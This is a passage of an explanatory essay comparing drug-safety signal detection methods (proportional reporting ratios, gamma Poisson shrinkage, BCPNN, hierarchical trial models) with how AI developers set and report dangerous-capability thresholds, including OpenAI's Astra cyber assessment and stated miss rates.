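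### How drug regulators search for side effects

Drug regulators have searched for weak signals among many candidates for decades. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, and analysts look for drugs and events that appear together unusually often. One measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), the share of a drug's reports that mention an event divided by the corresponding share for all other drugs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, points out that this ratio does not adjust for small counts or for the number of drug-event pairs that analysts examine.

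William DuMouchel dealt with both problems in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). His table had millions of cells, one for each drug-event combination, and most contained one report or none. For each cell, he calculated the expected number of reports, E, if the drug and the event were unrelated. He treated the actual number, N, as a random count with mean λ × E, where λ is the true reporting ratio and equals 1 when there is no association. He then shrank the observed ratios, N/E, by empirical Bayes, using a prior for λ estimated from the whole table.

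DuMouchel's prior combined two gamma distributions, a family of curves for positive quantities. A simplified version uses a single gamma distribution with a mean and variance of 1, which gives

shrunken ratio = (N + 1) / (E + 1).

| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower limit (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
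| 60 | 20 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The very large ratio in the top row comes from a single report, and shrinkage reduces it to 2. The FDA says shrinkage reduces false-positive signals, and several of its centres use a version called the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker (MGPS) for routine surveillance.

Analysts often report a signal only if the lower limit is at least 2. In the table, a threefold excess passes with 60 reports but fails with six. If the model is right, this rule requires a 95% probability that the true ratio is at least 2. By the cost formula, 95% would be the best threshold if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss.

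An upper-bound rule would be useless in a table of nearly empty cells, even though it seems the better fit for a screen meant to protect patients. In the simplified model, a cell with 0.01 expected reports and no actual ones has an upper limit of about 3, so the rule would flag it. The upper bound is much better suited to a list of forty hazards with plenty of data on each than to a search through millions of pairs.

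There is no single agreed threshold. *Data Mining in Drug Safety*, a review of published practice, lists thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for the PRR alone. It also found that analysts using MGPS differed over which quantity to compare with the threshold.

#### What the strict threshold misses

*Criteria Revision and Performance Comparison of Three Methods of Signal Detection* (2007) measures the errors these thresholds produce. The researchers simulated 1,000 databases modelled on a drug company's own, so they knew which side effects were real. On average, a database contained 11,407 drug-event pairs, of which 1,192 were real side effects. They compared the PRR with two methods that use shrinkage, MGPS and the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN). Specificity is the share of unrelated pairs that a method leaves unflagged.

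| Method | Real effects detected, original threshold | Specificity, original threshold | Real effects detected, threshold reset for 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR, no shrinkage | 49% | 95% | 44% |
| BCPNN, shrinkage | 45% | 99.6% | 62% |
| MGPS, shrinkage | 26% | 99.99% | 62% |

With its original threshold, MGPS missed almost three quarters of the real side effects, while the unshrunken ratio missed about half. At thresholds that gave every method the same rate of false alarms, both shrinkage methods detected more than the unshrunken ratio did. Shrinkage improved the ranking here because some drug-event pairs had much more data than others. In the suite of forty, every test was equally precise, so shrinkage left the ranking unchanged.

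Lowering the MGPS threshold increased the number of real side effects detected by about 430 per database and added about 510 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is at least 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. The researchers considered the original sensitivities unacceptably low for drug companies and recommended lower thresholds.

Rare events remained hard to detect. With separate BCPNN thresholds for common and rare events, the method found up to 75% of the real effects among common events but only 39% among rare ones. The researchers also tried the revised BCPNN method on the company's real data, with 173 known reactions to four drugs. It detected 51% of these reactions with a specificity of 89%, both lower than in the simulation.

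In the simulation, the shrinkage methods BCPNN and MGPS sacrificed sensitivity at their original thresholds, but not when the methods were compared at the same specificity. The idea that shrinkage itself sacrifices sensitivity is still common. *Safety assessment of laronidase*, a study of a drug for a rare inherited disease, describes BCPNN and MGPS as methods that favour specificity at the expense of sensitivity.

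Some recent studies are stricter still and report a signal only if four methods agree. *Disproportionality analysis of drug-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy using spontaneous reports*, on a rare brain infection, acknowledges that this may lose sensitivity. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* uses the same kind of agreement as a safeguard against multiple comparisons and makes no Bonferroni or false discovery correction, on the grounds that the analysis is meant to generate hypotheses. But a rule that requires every method to agree can never detect more than its least sensitive method. If the 26% sensitivity for MGPS applied to these databases, the combined rule would miss at least 74% of real side effects, which is a lot for a search that only generates hypotheses.

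#### Side effects in clinical trials

A clinical trial resembles an AI evaluation suite more closely than a database of reports does. Researchers compare a treated group with a control group on many types of adverse event, and the trial is usually too small to detect rare ones. *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (Berry and Berry, 2004) proposed a hierarchical model with three levels. The lowest is the type of event, such as nausea, the next is the body system, which groups related events, and the highest is all body systems together.

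The model shares information mostly within each body system, and to a lesser extent between systems. If a drug slightly increases nausea, vomiting and stomach pain, each result makes the other two more believable. If only one event in a body system increases by a similar amount, the model moves that estimate further towards zero. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials* (Xia, Ma and Carlin) extended the model to rates that account for how long each patient was observed.

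An AI evaluator could use the same structure by grouping tests into hazard areas. This would help detect several slight cyber capabilities in one model, as shrinking the eight cyber tests separately did in the suite of forty. It would also make it easier to miss a capability in an area where the model has no others, so the evaluator would still need to publish the raw estimates.

The safety section of ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics for clinical trials, accepts corrections for multiple tests but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern" (FDA edition). A Type II error is a missed detection. The guideline allows p-values to be used across many safety measures to flag differences that deserve attention. For showing that a drug has no unacceptable difference in safety, it describes confidence intervals as preferable to tests, because they show how imprecise the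 estimates are when events are rare.

ICH E9 also recommends that researchers report every sign of possible toxicity in the data, then account for the number of comparisons when they judge whether an effect is real. For AI evaluations, this would mean that a correction for multiple comparisons could change a result's label but could not remove the result from the report. However, the guideline does not give an acceptable rate of missed detections for safety data.

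An FDA (2024) presentation on trial design distinguishes adverse events that researchers named before the trial as plausible drug effects from unexpected signals found in a general search, which can lead to further analyses. AI evaluators could similarly distinguish the hazards on a suite's list from behaviours found by an automated search. A listed hazard has a higher prior probability of being real, so it should need less evidence to be reported.

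### What AI developers do near a threshold

OpenAI now leans towards precaution. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quoted the company's plan to evaluate each new model as though it could reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI pointed to scores on a hacking exercise, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A trend like that raises the probability, even before testing, that the next model has the capability. If that probability exceeds C/(C + M), preparing safeguards in advance is the better choice under the cost rule.

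A false Critical designation can do more harm than a false High one because it can slow research as well as sales. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

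OpenAI used the wording "cannot rule out" for Astra on August 7, 2026. According to its announcement, it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI was following an approach it had adopted in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology capabilities. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra might meet the threshold.

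OpenAI made its final judgement on September 1, after more evaluations. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model did meet the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

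OpenAI later judged that the precaution was correct. If the company had waited for a firm finding, it would have spent another 25 days developing the model without treating it as potentially Critical. But one correct alarm is not enough to estimate how often such alarms would be false.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also hard to interpret on its own, because taken literally it would apply to almost any model after a small enough test. OpenAI seems to use a narrower rule, since it justified the statement by citing Astra's strong performance. That would put its practice between a threshold for the estimate and one for the upper bound, but the company has not published the probability or confidence level that would trigger the statement.

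Anthropic applies different rules at each of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. For CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, it gave Claude Opus 5 the precautionary rating. For CB-2, which covers novel weapons, it relied more on the comparison with Claude Mythos 5, including the two failed runs of the protein-design exercise.

An upper-bound rule would give those two failures very little weight. If the runs were independent, the failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Anthropic had other evidence, and a comparison between two models can be informative even when neither result is precise. Still, a miss at CB-2 could be more harmful than one at CB-1, which is a reason for at least as much caution at CB-2. But the safeguards for CB-2 may also be more expensive, and the threshold depends only on the ratio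 of the harm from a miss to the expense of the safeguards.

### Stating an accepted rate of misses

No developer's safety framework appears to state an accepted rate of missed detections. OpenAI's, for example, requires it to "sufficiently minimize" risks but gives no number. A developer may be reluctant to quantify the harm of missing a weapons capability, but it could choose a miss rate instead, which would imply a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm.

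Suppose a developer decides to miss at most 10% of capabilities with an effect of 2. In the suite of forty, the threshold would be 0.72 and the report would contain about eight false alarms on average. This is the best threshold if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If eight false alarms are too many, the developer can collect more data instead of accepting more misses. With four times as many trials, a threshold of 1.36 keeps the miss rate at 10% and reduces the average number of false alarms to about 0.1.

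The stated miss rate would hold only for a given effect size and with full elicitation. If the evaluators elicited only half of each weak capability, the original suite, with its threshold of 0.72, would miss 39% of them. The larger suite would miss 76%, because its stricter threshold depends on the full effect showing up in the data. A developer that commits to a miss rate would therefore have to check it with planted capabilities, and Kaur's proposal to publish each test's power and positive control would let outsiders see whether the developer had done so.
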